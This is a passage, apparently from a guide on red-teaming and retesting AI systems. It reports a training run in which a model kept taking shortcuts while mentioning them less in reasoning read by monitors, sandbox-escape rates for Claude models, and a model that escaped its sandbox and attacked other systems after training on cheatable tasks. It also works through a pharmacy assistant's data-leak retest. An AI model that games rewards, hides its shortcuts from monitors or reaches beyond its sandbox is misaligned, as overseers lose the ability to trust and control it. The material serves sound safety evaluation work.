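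The hardest case to detect is a repair that hides the failure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a measured example involving reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams read it for signs of trouble. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

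| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning associated with shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of the problem. But if the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer words.

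The run was small and was not part of Argon or any other production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

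Anthropic found that it had also trained on the model's reasoning by mistake in a fraction of its training runs, because of several configuration errors. A red team should therefore retest what the system does, using evidence that the fix did not train or filter. The pharmacy's list of database lookups is one example, because nobody rewards the assistant for keeping it short.

### Anthropic's sandbox scores

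Even when a failure really has become rarer, it can be hard to tell which fix caused the improvement. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three Claude models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

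The scores seem to come from Siren, a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). It gives an agent a routine task and leaves something useful within reach outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misbehave much less often once outside. A reader who saw only the headline of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) could easily mistake 3.1% for the share of cases in which the model gets out at all.

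The fall from 39% to about 3% is too large to dismiss as chance, unless the test was tiny. But the three models differ in many ways, and Anthropic made many repairs during 2026. In April it froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including some that rewarded cheating and some that were broken. It rebuilt the review process and let a flagged task back in only after someone had fixed it. After the summer break-ins, it paused riskier training tasks for several weeks and added a monitor for escape attempts. It also improved its sandboxes, though that should not affect a score from a sandbox with deliberate holes.

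One experiment supports the idea that repairing the tasks helped. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe, so faulty tasks can cause this kind of behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 36-point fall came from removing them, because Anthropic never trained a second Mythos 5.2 with the faulty tasks left in. Mythos 5.2 is also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspects it is being tested, which might account for part of its good score.

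The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means even less. It amounts to two scenarios in a thousand.

A team can attribute an improvement to one fix only if it changes that fix and keeps everything else the same. Moonshot did this with its training data. O'Rahilly and Kaviani did something similar with measures that don't involve retraining, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, or giving it a way to report holes. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, so at best a rate of 30% would fall to about 1%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune another safeguard, which checks an agent's actions before they run. That is a sensible use of a test, but the safeguard then needs to be tested on scenarios that weren't used to tune it.

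### Retesting the pharmacy's repair

The engineering lead delivers the lookup repair on 20 November. An engineer reruns the direct test from the original finding, and the lookup refuses every request for someone else's order. A team under pressure to launch might stop testing at this point.

The testers next try 200 ordinary questions about orders. The assistant answered 196 of them properly before the repair and now answers 181. All 15 new failures involve people who look after someone else's prescriptions. For example, a woman who collects her father's heart tablets had always typed in his order number, but the lookup now rejects it. Blocking legitimate requests like hers counts as over-refusal even when the block comes from the lookup and the model never refuses.

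The engineers add a list of carers whom each customer has approved. That solves the woman's problem, but the threat model for goal A includes a former partner, who may well be on an old list. The chain therefore asks customers to confirm their carers every three months and lets them remove anyone immediately. Since the lookup has changed again, the whole retest starts over.

The team plans 400 attempts at goal A. It uses 100 to rerun the approaches that leaked before, and two testers from outside the chain make 300 new attempts. These testers know the threat model and the scope but have not seen the repair or the old transcripts. People who fixed a fault tend to attack the parts they have just strengthened, and testers who have read the old findings tend to write variations on them.

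| Part of the retest | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 45 tries of the approach that leaked most often, and five of each of the other eleven | No leaks |
| Direct check | Calls the lookup from each of the 20 invented accounts, for each of the 20 customers' orders | Returns 20 customers' own orders and two to approved carers; refuses the other 378 |
| Harmless requests | Repeats the 200 ordinary questions | Answers 195, compared with 196 before any repair |
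| Fresh attacks | 60 new approaches, five tries each | No successes in 300 attempts |

The evidence from the old cases is mixed. The strongest approach used to work about a third of the time, so its 45 failures in a row are convincing evidence that the fix stops it. The other eleven had each worked once in 25 tries. At that rate, their 55 new tries would have about an 11% chance of producing no leaks even without a fix.

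The results of the fresh attacks also need careful interpretation. Zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, or more if attempts using the same approach tend to fail together. The lookup's logs are more informative. During the 300 attempts, the assistant requested a stranger's record 19 times, and the lookup refused all 19 requests. So the assistant is about as easy to trick as it was before, and the other 281 attempts never tested the repair. The main reason to trust the repair is the direct check, which covered every combination of account and order in the test database and didn't depend on how the model behaved.

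The direct check covers only the lookup, so the testers use some of their fresh attempts to look for other ways to reach the data, such as through the assistant's messages to customers or notes left from an earlier conversation. They also test what happens when a customer removes a carer halfway through a chat. The lookup correctly refuses the carer's next request.

Goal B has its own retest because the redesign changed the assistant's instructions. On the 100 suspicious but harmless questions, the assistant sends more people to a pharmacist than before, and the chief pharmacist accepts this in writing. In the planned count, two replies break the dosing policy. The pharmacists rate both as medium, so the result is within the limit the chain set before testing. There is also no confirmed leak or outstanding request for a delay, so the plan allows the launch.

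The team keeps the old cases as regression tests. Each stored case contains the whole conversation, the account and database it needs, the result that counts as a pass, and the name of the person to call if it fails. The team runs them after every change to the lookup, instructions or filters, and whenever the developer updates the rented model. It is easy to forget to run them after a model update, because nobody at the pharmacy has changed anything.

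Exact checks, such as the 400 calls to the lookup, have to pass every time. Cases that depend on the model's replies need repeated runs. To be 99% sure of catching a returning failure, the team needs about 11 runs if it used to occur in 36% of runs, and more than 110 if it used to occur in 4%. The pharmacy runs the tests for the rarer failures less often, and overnight.

Some of the test cases should stay hidden from the engineers. If they can see every case, they will eventually adjust the assistant until it passes those cases in particular, as the product engineer did with the phrase "missed dose". The outside testers hold back 30 of their 60 approaches and report only whether the assistant passes each one. When it fails a hidden case, the engineers need to see that case, so the testers move it to the open set and write a new one to replace it.
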